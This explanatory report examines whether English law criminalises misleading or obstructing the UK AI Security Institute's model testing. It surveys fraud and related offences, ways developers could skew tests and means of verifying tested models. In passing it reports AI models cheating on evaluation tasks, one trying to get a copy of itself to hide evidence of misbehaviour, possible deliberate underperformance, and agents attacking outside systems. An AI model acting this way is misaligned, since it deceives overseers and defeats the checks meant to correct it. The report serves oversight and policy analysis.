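# Criminal offences for obstructing or misleading a UK frontier AI testing body

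## Is it a crime to mislead the AI Security Institute today?

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is the UK government body that tests frontier models, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models. The government founded it in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in 2025. Its main job is to test new models before and after their release and to address any harmful capabilities it finds, as Rough explains in *AI safety* (2026), a House of Commons Library briefing. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament in a written answer, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), that AISI had tested over 30 models by April 2026.

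Parliament has never made it an offence to lie to AISI. English law also has no general crime of lying to a public official, unlike US federal law. A developer that misleads AISI today commits a crime only if the lie falls within an offence that exists for another purpose, usually fraud, and most of the lies worth worrying about probably don't.

In a typical pre-release test, the developer and AISI first agree on the dates and subjects. The developer then gives AISI access to a checkpoint, a version of the model saved during training, which should be close to the version it plans to release. Sometimes it also supplies a version with the safety filters switched off, so that testers can see what the model could do without them. AISI's staff give the model questions and longer tasks, in hacking for instance, and try to bring out its full capabilities using prompts, software tools, computing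 power and sometimes extra training. They call this elicitation. Other staff try to break the safeguards. AISI sends its findings to the developer, often with suggested fixes, and the developer decides whether to release the model. AISI has to rely on the company's word about which checkpoint it has received, which safeguards are running and what the company's own tests found.

AISI has no legal power to make a company share a model, so it relies on developers' goodwill (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*). In 2024 a committee of MPs reported that the institute had been unable to access some developers' models, despite what companies had agreed at the November 2023 AI summit. The committee wanted the government to identify any developers that had refused (covered by Rowe in *MPs on AI*). A developer may also withhold a model because its own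 government wants it to. The White House, for example, has asked developers to withhold models from AISI.

Outsiders can't easily tell which companies cooperate with AISI. In January 2026 an MP asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given AISI the kind of early access that Google DeepMind gave to its Gemini 3 model. Narayan (2026) replied, in *Artificial Intelligence*, that the government does not give a running commentary on such matters. The memoranda of understanding that the government signed with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2025 are public and, by their own terms, not legally binding. Most of the detailed terms on which AISI receives a particular model are not public. Some of them, such as those on confidentiality, may well be binding contracts, which would matter for one of the fraud offences below.

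### What a prosecutor has to prove

This section covers the law of England and Wales; Scotland has its own criminal law. Most crimes require both conduct, such as making a statement, destroying a file or blocking a door, and a fault element, which is the defendant's state of mind. The prosecution must make the court sure of both. The fault element may be intention, knowledge that a statement is false, or recklessness, which means being aware of a risk that the statement is false and unreasonably taking it. For most offences, an engineer who sends AISI a wrong figure believing it is right is not guilty, because the fault element is missing.

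Minor offences go to magistrates, who sit without a jury and can pass only short prison sentences. The most serious go to the Crown Court, where a jury decides guilt. Many offences in between, including fraud, can go to either. Parliament sets a maximum sentence for each offence, but judges rarely impose it because they reserve it for the worst imaginable case.

A regulator with the power to impose civil penalties can itself fine a company, normally on proof that a breach is more likely than not, and nobody gets a criminal record or goes to prison. AISI can't impose civil penalties either. If it catches a developer lying, it can complain, stop testing, tell ministers, or make the lie public.

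### Fraud

Section 2 of the Fraud Act 2006, which covers fraud by false representation, at first sight fits a lie to a tester very well. If a company tells AISI that the checkpoint under test is the one it will release, but has supplied a weaker one, it has made a representation. The same is true if the circumstances only imply the claim, or if an employee types it into an automated form, since the Act covers statements submitted to machines. A representation is false if it is untrue or misleading and the person making it knows that it is, or might be. The prosecution need not prove that AISI believed it, but must prove dishonesty. Under the Supreme Court's decision in *Ivey v Genting Casinos* (2017), the test is whether ordinary decent people would consider the conduct dishonest, given what the defendant actually knew or believed. A jury would readily find swapping the checkpoint dishonest.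 The maximum sentence is ten years in prison.

The last element is the obstacle, because the defendant must intend, by making the false statement, to make a gain or to cause someone a loss (or expose them to the risk of one), and section 5 of the Act limits gain and loss to money and other property. Gain includes keeping what one already has, but the definition still excludes most of what a lie to AISI would damage, since neither public safety nor the accuracy of the advice that ministers receive is property.

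AISI can't stop a company from launching a model, so the company's revenue doesn't obviously depend on lying to AISI. This weakens the reply a prosecutor would make, that frontier models earn billions and a developer lies to get one to market on time. The link between the lie and the gain mattered in *R v Gilbert* (2012), where the Court of Appeal quashed a conviction over false statements made to open a bank account. The trial judge had not properly put to the jury whether the defendant intended those statements themselves to bring her money or property. A hope of later profit was not automatically enough.

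The case is much stronger when a payment depends on AISI's findings. If an investor or a government department has agreed to pay once AISI reports no serious problem, a lie that secures the report looks like ordinary fraud. The case is weaker when the motive is to avoid embarrassment, keep a rival from learning something, or spare a team three weeks of rework. Those motives seem at least as likely, and section 2 may not cover any of them.

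Section 3 covers fraud by failing to disclose information, but only where there is a legal duty to disclose it. This offence seems closer to the main concern, which is that a company will find something alarming in its own tests and keep quiet. The Law Commission, whose 2002 report on fraud was the basis for the Act, said such duties can arise from statutes, contracts of the utmost good faith (typically insurance), the express or implied terms of other contracts, trade custom, and relationships of trust such as that between trustee and beneficiary. No statute requires a developer to tell AISI anything about its models. A memorandum that disclaims legal force creates no legal duty to disclose, and neither does a moral obligation to be candid with one's testers.

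A binding contract could change that. If AISI made access subject to an enforceable agreement that obliged the developer to hand over its own adverse test results, deliberately withholding them would breach a legal duty, and section 3 could apply without new legislation. However, the prosecution would still have to prove an intention to gain or cause loss in money or property, and a developer could refuse to sign the agreement.

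Withholding information sometimes falls under section 2. A company that gives a half-true answer has made a misleading representation, whether or not it had a duty to answer. A developer is therefore legally safest if it says nothing, which is an odd incentive in a testing regime.

### Older offences

Conspiracy to defraud comes from court decisions rather than statute. It is an agreement between two or more people to use dishonesty to deprive someone of something they are or might be entitled to, or to injure their property rights. It too carries up to ten years in prison. It is relevant here because courts have extended it to the deception of public officials. In *Welham v Director of Public Prosecutions* (1960), the House of Lords accepted that one can defraud an official by deceiving him into acting contrary to his public duty, even if nobody loses money. Prosecutors later used the principle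 against people who tricked officials over work permits.

That avoids the problem of gain, and on paper conspiracy to defraud is the best fit of the general offences for a company whose staff agree to deceive AISI. An official who issues permits has a legal duty to issue them only to those who qualify, but it is less clear what duty an AISI researcher breaches by writing an honest report on the wrong checkpoint. A prosecutor could argue that it is the duty to give ministers sound advice, but that is much vaguer than a permit rule, and no court seems to have ruled on anything like it. Judges have also grown wary of the offence. In *R v Evans* (2014), about a mining company's scheme to shed the cost of restoring old opencast sites, a High Court judge dismissed the Serious Fraud Office's case before trial. He held that a conspiracy to defraud needs some unlawfulness in its aim or its means,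 and that sharp dealing to the disadvantage of public authorities was not enough. The Attorney General's guidance also tells prosecutors to consider statutory offences first, and the charge can't be used against someone who acted alone.

Forgery is narrower than that but easier to apply where it fits. Under the Forgery and Counterfeiting Act 1981, a document is false if it misstates who made it, when, or in what circumstances. Electronic records count. The forger must intend someone to accept the document as genuine and to act to their own or another's prejudice. Prejudice includes acting on the document in the course of one's duties, so prosecutors need not prove a financial motive. A backdated test log or an invented report from an outside laboratory could qualify, but a genuine company report containing false numbers would not, because its stated origin is true.

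Deleting the logs of an embarrassing AISI test run would ordinarily not be perverting the course of justice, because the test is research and nobody is under investigation. The offence seems the natural charge for destroying evidence, carries a maximum sentence of life imprisonment and does not have to involve money. However, it applies only where there are court proceedings, existing or imminent, or an investigation that might lead to them. The Court of Appeal applied that limit in *R v Selvage and Morgan* (1982), where the defendants had tried to have penalty endorsements wiped from official driving records. It quashed their convictions because no proceedings were under way or in prospect.

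That could change after an accident. In *Artificial intelligence update*, Narayan (2026) told the Commons in September about several incidents over the summer in which AI agents had done things their operators never intended. If police opened an inquiry into such an incident and an employee wiped records to defeat it, the offence would readily apply. Rough notes that the government's response to the incidents includes a new "agentic AI incident response capability", but a lie to that team would fall under the offence only if a prosecution or a lawsuit was already a realistic prospect.

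Section 5 of the Perjury Act 1911, which is little used, makes it a crime to knowingly and wilfully make a materially false statement in a document that an Act of Parliament authorises or requires the person to make, or in an oral answer that an Act requires. The maximum sentence is two years in prison. No Act requires anyone to answer AISI's questions, so the section is of no use today. If Parliament simply required developers by statute to answer a testing body's questions, the offence would probably cover deliberate lies as soon as that duty took effect. It would not cover reckless false statements, refusals to answer or hidden files.

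### The one statutory scheme for testing AI models

The Crime and Policing Act 2026 already lets ministers authorise people to test AI models in one narrow field, illegal sexual imagery, and above all images of child sexual abuse. Testers in this field need authorisation because the test itself can be a crime, a problem that AISI's ordinary work doesn't have. The Protection of Children Act 1978 makes it an offence to make an indecent image of a child, including a computer-generated one that looks like a photograph, so somebody who prompts a model to find out whether it will produce such images risks committing the offence if it does. When the government brought the provisions forward in November 2025, it said they would let ministers authorise developers and child-protection bodies such as the Internet Watch Foundation, which finds and removes abuse images online, to run these tests without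 breaking the law. It said the provisions would also let testers check models' safeguards against extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent.

The scheme permits testing by lifting criminal liability from the tester. Nothing in the government's account of it obliges a developer to submit a model or answer questions about one. The children's charity NSPCC objected at the time that developers should have a duty to test. The scheme is therefore of limited use as a template for frontier testing, but it shows that Parliament is willing to legislate specifically for AI testing and can write a list of trusted testers into law.

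Section 248 of the same Act gives ministers a separate power to make regulations on AI safety, particularly on illegal AI-generated content. They had not used it by October 2026, according to Rough.

### What Parliament has asked for and what the government has said

Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding regulation of the companies that develop the most powerful models. No such law has followed, and calls for one became more specific during 2026. In July the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body, asked for a dedicated regulator able to compel access to models for testing and set conditions for their release, as reported in MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). On 14 September the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) called for an AI bill and a new regulator, with strong sanctions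 for organisations whose use of AI damages human rights. The committee of MPs and peers also observed that regulators cannot test systems before release or stop a release they think too dangerous, as ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* reported.

The proposal that matters most for testing came from the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee. On 13 October the committee heard from former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, then representatives of four large developers, then AISI (*House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks*, 2026). Its report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), was published on 18 November and lists ten gaps in the UK's arrangements, including the lack of statutory powers for model access and the lack of independent verification of safety claims. The MPs write that AISI "is not a regulator". They warn that,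 while cooperation stays voluntary, a company can keep an unreleased model from AISI, stay silent about an incident, or do nothing if AISI disputes its view of a model's safety.

The evidence on verification was that companies apply different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether they have met them. The proposed remedy, as summarised by the Society for Computers & Law, an association for technology lawyers, is an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session. Developers of designated high-risk systems would have to support their safety claims with evidence and give independent evaluators meaningful access. A new regulator, separate from AISI, could require independent verification, pause risky training and testing, delay or forbid deployment, and suspend services. AISI would supply technical evidence, and ministers would decide how much risk is acceptable.

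Offences of lying to an official normally cover lies told to whoever has the legal power to ask for the information. If the new regulator is separate from AISI and only the regulator has that power, a developer could mislead AISI or a private evaluator with no more risk of prosecution than today, even though the regulator would rely on their findings. Any new offence would have to cover misleading the people who run the tests. In its summary, the committee calls for criminal law against the misuse of models to do harm, but does not list an offence of misleading a tester.

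In a letter to the committee's chair on 23 September, Narayan (2026) said the government was "keeping the full range of potential interventions under consideration". But its November reply to the Joint Committee on Human Rights undertook only to keep the existing framework under review, with no commitment to an AI bill, a statutory oversight body or a statutory basis for AISI, according to Society for Computers & Law's *This week's Tech-law round-up*. Backbenchers have proposed their own legislation, most recently an Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which Mondaq's *What Should AI Regulation Look Like* places in a succession of private members' bills on AI.

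On 30 November the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, gave evidence to the Liaison Committee, the group of select committee chairs that questions prime ministers. *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, an Associated Press report carried by WSOC-TV, says he told them AI was at a "tipping point" where it could become a technology that does significant harm. He wants other countries to agree on four guardrails, two of which bear directly on testing: developers should be open about what they know of the risks, and independent experts should be able to check that developers are managing them. The UK's own approach is still voluntary. According to 10 Downing Street's account, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, Burnham has asked AI companies to be transparent and has offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation. He promised to pass the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill,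 which toughens security rules for essential services and brings in data centres, but the account mentions no bill on frontier models.

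## How could a developer mislead or obstruct a model test?

The developer chooses the checkpoint that AISI tests, usually runs it on its own servers, limits how much AISI can use it, and keeps the records of its own tests. It can spoil a test at any of these points, deliberately or by accident, and outsiders often cannot tell which.

### Meta's Llama 4 entry on LMArena

Meta entered one version of its Llama 4 Maverick model in a popularity ranking and released another. The ranking is run by LMArena, a website where visitors read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. When Meta launched Maverick on 5 April 2025, its announcement gave the LMArena score of an "experimental chat version" in a sentence about the model's value for money. Three days later, LMArena's operators said Meta "should have made it clearer" that its entry was a version customised to please human voters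 (both statements quoted in Willison, 2025).

The experimental version of Meta's Maverick had reached second place on LMArena, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Llama's Mixture of Vision-Language Experts*. LMArena published over 2,000 of the head-to-head comparisons, in which Meta's entry gave long, heavily formatted answers full of emoticons (The Decoder, *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests*, 2025). LMArena then ranked the publicly downloadable version below several older models, including GPT-4o (AI News). A user quoted in Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* found it in 32nd place.

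Meta replied that it often tries different variants of a model and that this one was optimised for chat. Some AI researchers accused it of manipulating the ranking, but none of this establishes that Meta meant to deceive anyone. It had put "Experimental" in the entry's name, and LMArena did not specifically forbid customised entries, according to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*. But Meta didn't tell readers that the score belonged to a different model from the one they could download. Internal messages might settle the question, for instance by showing whether the people who wrote the announcement knew how the public version scored.

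LMArena could check the released model because Meta publishes Llama's weights, the numbers produced by training that make up the model, but AISI mostly tests models whose weights are secret. Meta also wanted a high score, whereas a developer tested by AISI would usually have more reason to want a low one, at least on tests of hacking or weapons knowledge.

### Getting access in time

The simplest way to avoid a test is to delay it until the model is on sale. A company could prolong the contract negotiations or the security checks, or repeatedly promise a checkpoint and then postpone it. However, a handover can also be late because training finished late or because somebody outside the company asked it to wait.

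Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 without giving it to AISI first. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* says this was the first time Anthropic had left AISI out of pre-release testing. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a Commons committee chair that Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the US had access, but NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* repeats a Bloomberg report that Anthropic gave AISI no explanation.

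Three weeks later Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched two GPT-6 models. Politico's sources said these were among the models the White House wanted to keep from AISI, at least until US authorities had tested them. If so, the companies were following a government's request. In October Narayan announced that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* points out that he did not list them all.

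Testers also cause delays. The AI Security Institute paused its riskiest cyber tests after its own AI agents took unintended action against real people during a hacking test. It was able to resume most testing only around 1 October, according to its paper *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

To tell stalling from an honest delay, an investigator would mainly want to know when AISI asked for access, when the company saved the checkpoint, and when anyone else got it. If large customers had been trying the model for three weeks while the company told AISI that it wasn't ready, the excuse would be hard to believe. A written request from the White House would suggest that the delay was honest.

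Even without stalling, testers get little time. Outside access rarely starts more than a few weeks before launch and depends on the developer's discretion, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). The blogger miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, collected the periods that developers and testers have disclosed. The list needs some caution, since miclchen compiled it with an AI model and only spot-checked it, and companies often disclose nothing. Some of its entries are:

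| Model and release date | Tester | What the tester had |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | An earlier checkpoint, for 7 days |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Access from four weeks before release, with three weeks of testing |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | AISI | An early snapshot, from 7 days before release |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | AISI | 8 days of testing |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | AISI | 3 working days |
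| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | Two pre-release checkpoints, for 8 days |

METR is a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do on their own, and SecureBio tests them for biological risks. For comparison, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days of testing as appropriate for most types of serious risk. None of the periods in the table shows bad faith. Companies are in a hurry to launch, and one would expect short tests when the tester has no right to a longer one.

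### Which checkpoint the tester receives

Suppose AISI asks for the most capable version of a model. The company sends the checkpoint it saved on 3 March, although its own tests a week later showed that a newer checkpoint is much better at hacking. If the people who replied to AISI knew about the newer checkpoint, they have withheld a stronger model. If the company saved it only after the handover, nobody has done anything wrong yet, though the company should probably tell AISI about it.

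This kind of change is routine. METR says that OpenAI gave it an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5 a week before release. Apollo Research, another testing organisation, received one checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and a second on 26 January, and Anthropic launched the model on 5 February. *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 2* quotes a passage saying that Anthropic's own dangerous-capability tests covered two partly trained snapshots as well as the final model. A system card is the report a developer publishes about a model's abilities and risks. A reader who sees only "we tested Opus 4.6" can't tell which version produced a given score.

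A developer can also send a version that it does not plan to release and describe it as the release candidate. Unlike in the previous case, the tested model need not be weaker overall. It might, for instance, have stronger safeguards than the public version, so that AISI's report describes safeguards the released model does not have.

But the testers may want the difference. AISI, for example, sometimes receives versions without safety filters. The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* describes US developers also giving their government's testers versions with reduced safeguards. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI supplied both the final checkpoint and a "railfree" version, apparently one without the usual safeguards. METR's report names both, and few, if any, reports are clearer about which versions were tested.

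A training run leaves a dated list of saved checkpoints. The company's internal test results show how well each one performed and when staff found out. The release approval shows which one the company had decided to launch. Together with the message that offered AISI a checkpoint, these records would normally show whether the sender knew of a better version or a different release plan. They are less useful if the company had not yet decided which checkpoint to release, since teams often keep several candidates until late in the process.

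### Tools, time and computing budget

A test of the right checkpoint can still give the wrong result, because the result also depends on the harness and the budget. The harness is the software around a model that helps it work through long tasks by letting it use tools, remember earlier steps and retry after a mistake. Testers usually count the budget in tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes.

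A developer that wanted a reassuring result could supply the real model but cap AISI's usage, or not disclose a tool that its own engineers rely on. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance in AISI's simulated hacking exercises by up to 59%, and that performance was still rising at the highest budget. It also reports that GPT-5.5 did better on OpenAI's own hacking exercises when the harness condensed earlier work to keep the important parts available to the model.

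A developer may have good, innocent reasons for limiting a test. Computing power is scarce in the weeks before a launch, and a company may have to ration its own staff. It may fear that an outside harness will leak secrets. Its engineers may not know that a tool matters until someone tries it. Short access has much the same effect as a low budget, because testers get only as far as basic prompting, as *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) points out. Apollo declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because it expected the necessary experiments to take a significant amount of time. AISI, which had three working days, could also have declined.

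The best evidence here is probably a comparison with the resources the company gave its own testers. "We were short of computers" is a weak answer if those testers ran the same hacking test with ten times the budget and a better harness, and the team that dealt with AISI knew this. The answer is strong if the company's testers had the same limits as AISI. OpenAI says it now gives outside testers specific guidance on getting the most from its models, and METR received a setup guide for GPT-5.6 Sol. Such a guide is useful evidence because it records what the developer knew about good elicitation on that date.

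Agreeing on access before a test starts would prevent some disputes. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that evaluators settle in advance which systems, documents and staff they can use, so that a developer can't easily cut access once the findings become uncomfortable. It also acknowledges that nobody can foresee everything an evaluator will need. A refusal halfway through a test might therefore be obstruction or a reasonable response to an unforeseen request.

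### What the developer reports about its own tests

A company that wants to call a model safe can test it with only simple prompts and a small budget, then truthfully tell AISI that the model failed the tasks. It can also leave the safeguards on during a capability test and count every refusal as an inability. *Expanding External Access* describes a related case in which developers report only results with safeguards applied, so the model looks less dangerous than it would be if somebody later broke the safeguards.

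Such a report is hard to prove false because honest measurements differ so much. METR tried to estimate GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, meaning the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes in half of its attempts. The model cheated often, for example by extracting hidden code that contained the answer. METR got about 11 hours when it counted cheating as failure, 71 hours when it discarded those attempts, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. It did not consider any of these measurements robust. Two employees of a developer could therefore sincerely report 11 hours and 270 hours from the same data.

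Staff judgement adds more room for disagreement. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily do the job of an entry-level researcher at the company. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* says this conclusion rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees, because the model had reached the top of most of the relevant tests. If three of the 16 had disagreed, leaving them out would be misleading, but nobody could call the majority view a lie. The science of testing also isn't improving as fast as the models. Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher, says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that moving from single models to groups of agents introduces many more sources of variation.

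So a single low score is weak evidence about a developer's honesty, and a list of all the runs, including those the company discarded, is much better. If a team ran a test five times, got one alarming result and reported the other four as the whole test, the list would show it. Under OpenAI's playbook, testers should report the exact system, the tools, the budget, the elicitation methods and the checks for cheating or refusals. They should also call the score a lower bound if performance is still rising with more budget. A developer that followed those rules could still report a wrong result, but it would be much harder to do so deliberately without being noticed.

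Models themselves might deliberately underperform. The research that OpenAI cites found little sign of this in GPT-5.5, but the model often showed signs of suspecting that it was being tested, which makes the result harder to interpret. A company that trained its model to behave differently under test, as Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to pass emissions tests, would be in a very different position from one that failed to notice its model doing so.

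### Known incidents

A developer may know of something that no outside test would reveal, such as an episode in which the model escaped its restrictions while staff were using it. OpenAI told METR about several incidents involving GPT-5.6 Sol, including attempts by the model to have another copy of itself conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR took the disclosure as a good sign, but it could not have found these incidents through its own tests and could not know whether the list was complete. METR's earlier work on GPT-5 has the same weakness. *Progress Report June-August 2025* (METR, 2025) says that OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist" made METR more confident that its results weren't misleading.

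Leaving out an incident is deliberate if the person who answers the tester's question knows about the incident and understands that the question covers it. This is hard to prove in a large company. The security team may have logged an alert that the policy team never saw, or engineers may have disagreed about whether the model broke out or merely used a permission that somebody forgot to remove. The alert, the list of people who opened it and the drafts of the answer to AISI would help to distinguish a deliberate omission from an honest one. A precise question would help more, because "Has the model ever accessed a system it had no permission to use?" leaves less room for honest disagreement than a question about "significant safety incidents".

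A developer can also narrow an investigation from the start. After OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI asked the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, as Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported. The limit may have been sensible, since many of the key events fell within that week, but it meant the report couldn't cover what came before.

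A tester might also learn from employees what the company left out. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (October 2026) reported that OpenAI had fired three people, two of whom believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this and said all three had broken its rules on handling sensitive information. Whichever account is right, staff who fear dismissal will tell a tester less.

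### Logs and publication

Test logs record what the model did, step by step, and an investigator can't reconstruct a disputed run without them. Companies routinely delete data, so deleting logs after a request for them may be innocent, even though it looks bad. For example, an automatic rule may delete logs after 30 days to save space or to keep privacy promises to customers. The retention rule and the date the company adopted it would show whether a deletion was routine, and the deletion record would show whether a person or a timer did it. The case is harder to judge if the company receives a request on day 20 and nobody switches off the timer. The company may only have been careless, or someone may have remembered the timer and chosen to let it run.

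In the Hugging Face investigation, transcripts were missing, but none were reported deleted. METR and Redwood planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that a more complete set of transcripts arrived only on the last visit, after the researchers had flagged gaps in the data. The two nonprofits praised the access that OpenAI eventually gave them. The report doesn't suggest that anyone hid the transcripts on purpose, and an incomplete first batch is unsurprising because the logs of large AI systems are widely scattered. But if the researchers hadn't noticed the gaps, they would have drawn their conclusions from partial data.

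A developer's last opportunity to interfere is when the results are published. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement that gave OpenAI the legal right to block conclusions based on non-public information. METR says that OpenAI's review was informally understood to be about trade secrets and that the review changed no conclusions. METR also tells readers not to treat the work as robust formal oversight, which seems right.

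Reuters reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had been seeking strict control over what evaluators working inside their offices could publish. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before control their own conclusions, though it reserved a right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it redacts confidential information but doesn't seek approval over the full text. For the Hugging Face report, METR and Redwood edited the structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's feedback. They stood by their findings, but said the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders in had influenced some of their choices. A developer can influence a report this way without asking for anything improper. A third party who could see successive drafts, with a reason for each cut, could at least check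 whether the company had removed a trade secret or something embarrassing.

### Checking that the tested model is the released one

AISI can repeat its tests after release, and it needs no cooperation from the developer if the model is on public sale. METR has tested models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen without company involvement, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, and LMArena tested Llama 4 in much the same way. But a retest happens only once the public has the model. The public version has its safeguards on, so AISI must compare the retest with an earlier test under the same conditions. It must also run each test several times, because a gap between two scores is not evidence of a difference between the models if repeated runs of one model vary by as much.

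A cryptographic fingerprint, or hash, gives a more exact answer. It is a short string of characters that a computer calculates from the weights. The same weights always give the same string, changing even one number gives a different string, and nobody can work backwards from the string to the model. The developer could give AISI the hash of the tested checkpoint, then the hash of the released model on release day, without revealing the weights. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) describes a related tool, a cryptographic commitment, which ties a company to one model during an audit without revealing the model, so the company cannot switch models afterwards.

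However, the hash alone proves only that the developer has a file with that fingerprint. AISI sends questions over the internet and needs to know that this file produced the answers. One solution uses a trusted execution environment, a sealed-off part of a chip that can sign a statement about the software it is running. In *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026), the sealed environment hashes the weights once at startup and signs the hash together with a one-time number, so nobody can reuse an old signed statement. A regulator then checks the signature and compares the hash with the expected one.

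This method is not ready for everyday use. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimated that matching a model at training, testing and deployment in this way was one to four years away, and left open whether existing AI chips could be made secure enough. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) adds that the method does not protect against a provider that controls the whole system for issuing the certificates. This is a serious objection here because the provider is the party under suspicion.

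Another approach is to have the developer prove mathematically that a particular model produced a particular answer. Existing proofs take hundreds of seconds per question for models with billions of weights, and frontier models are larger. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that cuts the time from minutes to milliseconds by checking a sample of the calculation, but the proofs are somewhat larger and the guarantee is statistical rather than full.

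All these methods detect any change in the weights, and even a harmless one, such as a bug fix or a compressed version that runs faster, would produce a new hash. A mismatch therefore gives AISI a reason to ask questions and perhaps to retest, but it isn't evidence of dishonesty. A fingerprint that covers only the weights can also miss changes that matter, because a company can alter the instructions, tools or filters around a model without changing the weights.

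Embedded evaluators, who work inside the company, could see things that a hash can't show, such as why a team chose one checkpoint over another. Anthropic says its evaluators will have access comparable to an employee's and will be able to watch training and speak to staff. It has picked Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, as the first. Anthropic will pay for the work, and it already runs a joint business group with Accenture. The joint group seems at odds with an open letter in which evaluators argued that embedded assessors should have no other significant business with the company, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports.

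A cheaper measure that would work with today's technology would be for the developer to keep a sealed copy of every checkpoint it gives to AISI, along with its settings and logs, and give AISI the copy's hash on the day of the handover. If a dispute arose later, investigators could rerun the old tests on the stored copy and compare it with the released model. METR wants a similar ability after serious incidents to run the models involved, read complete transcripts and interview staff, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. A stored copy can't show what anyone intended, but it would stop the developer and AISI from arguing about which model AISI had tested.

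## What do health and safety, competition and financial services law make criminal?

Criminal law has backed safety inspectors, competition officials and financial regulators for decades. Someone who lies to them, or destroys what they are looking for, can go to prison. The prosecutor doesn't have to show that the liar wanted money or property, a requirement that is the main obstacle to using the Fraud Act for a lie to AISI. The Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, the Competition Act 1998 and the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 are therefore the obvious sources of wording that Parliament could reuse for model testing. The three Acts treat lies similarly, but differ a good deal in how they treat people who simply refuse to cooperate.

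The offences apply to any person, which in English law includes a company. Each Act also sets out when directors share the company's liability.

### Health and safety

Section 20, in Part I of the 1974 Act, lets an inspector from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) or a local council enter a workplace without suspecting anyone of wrongdoing. The inspector can enter at any reasonable time, or at any time if the situation may be dangerous. The inspector can then examine the place, take photographs and samples, copy documents, and order people not to disturb a room or machine. If something looks dangerous, the inspector can have it dismantled or tested. Anyone who probably has relevant information must answer questions and sign a declaration that the answers are true. People must also give the inspector any necessary facilities and help within their control.

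A model tester would probably need that last power more than the right of entry, because someone in the developer's server room would learn very little without help from the company's staff.

HSE's *Obtaining evidence using section 20 powers* explains the limits of these powers to inspectors. The Act gives inspectors no power to search premises, so they need written consent to look through filing cabinets. They can take an original document away only to copy it. They should normally ask the firm to print the computer records they need, and the guide suggests copying a whole hard drive only in exceptional cases. Each use of a power must be necessary, justified and proportionate, and a court may exclude improperly obtained evidence.

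The offences are in section 33(1) of the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974. The broadest one relevant here is paragraph (e), breaching a requirement that an inspector has imposed under section 20. It does not specify a state of mind or provide a defence of reasonable excuse, so a manager who fails to hand over a maintenance log is apparently guilty whether he refused on principle or forgot, although an inspector would be unlikely to prosecute him for forgetting. Paragraph (f) makes it an offence to prevent, or try to prevent, another person from appearing before an inspector or answering an inspector's question. It would apply, for instance, to a manager who sends a witness home before the inspector can speak to her.

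Paragraph (h) covers intentionally obstructing an inspector. The Act doesn't define obstruction, but courts have read the word widely in cases about the police. In *Hinchliffe v Sheldon* (1955), a publican's son shouted a warning to his parents that officers were outside, and the officers had to wait several minutes to get in. The court held that he had obstructed them because he had made their job harder. But in *Rice v Connolly* (1966), the court held that a man who refused to answer a constable's questions had not obstructed him, because the law did not oblige him to answer. A developer that ignores AISI's questions today is in much the same position, but it could no longer rely on that case if a statute obliged it to answer.

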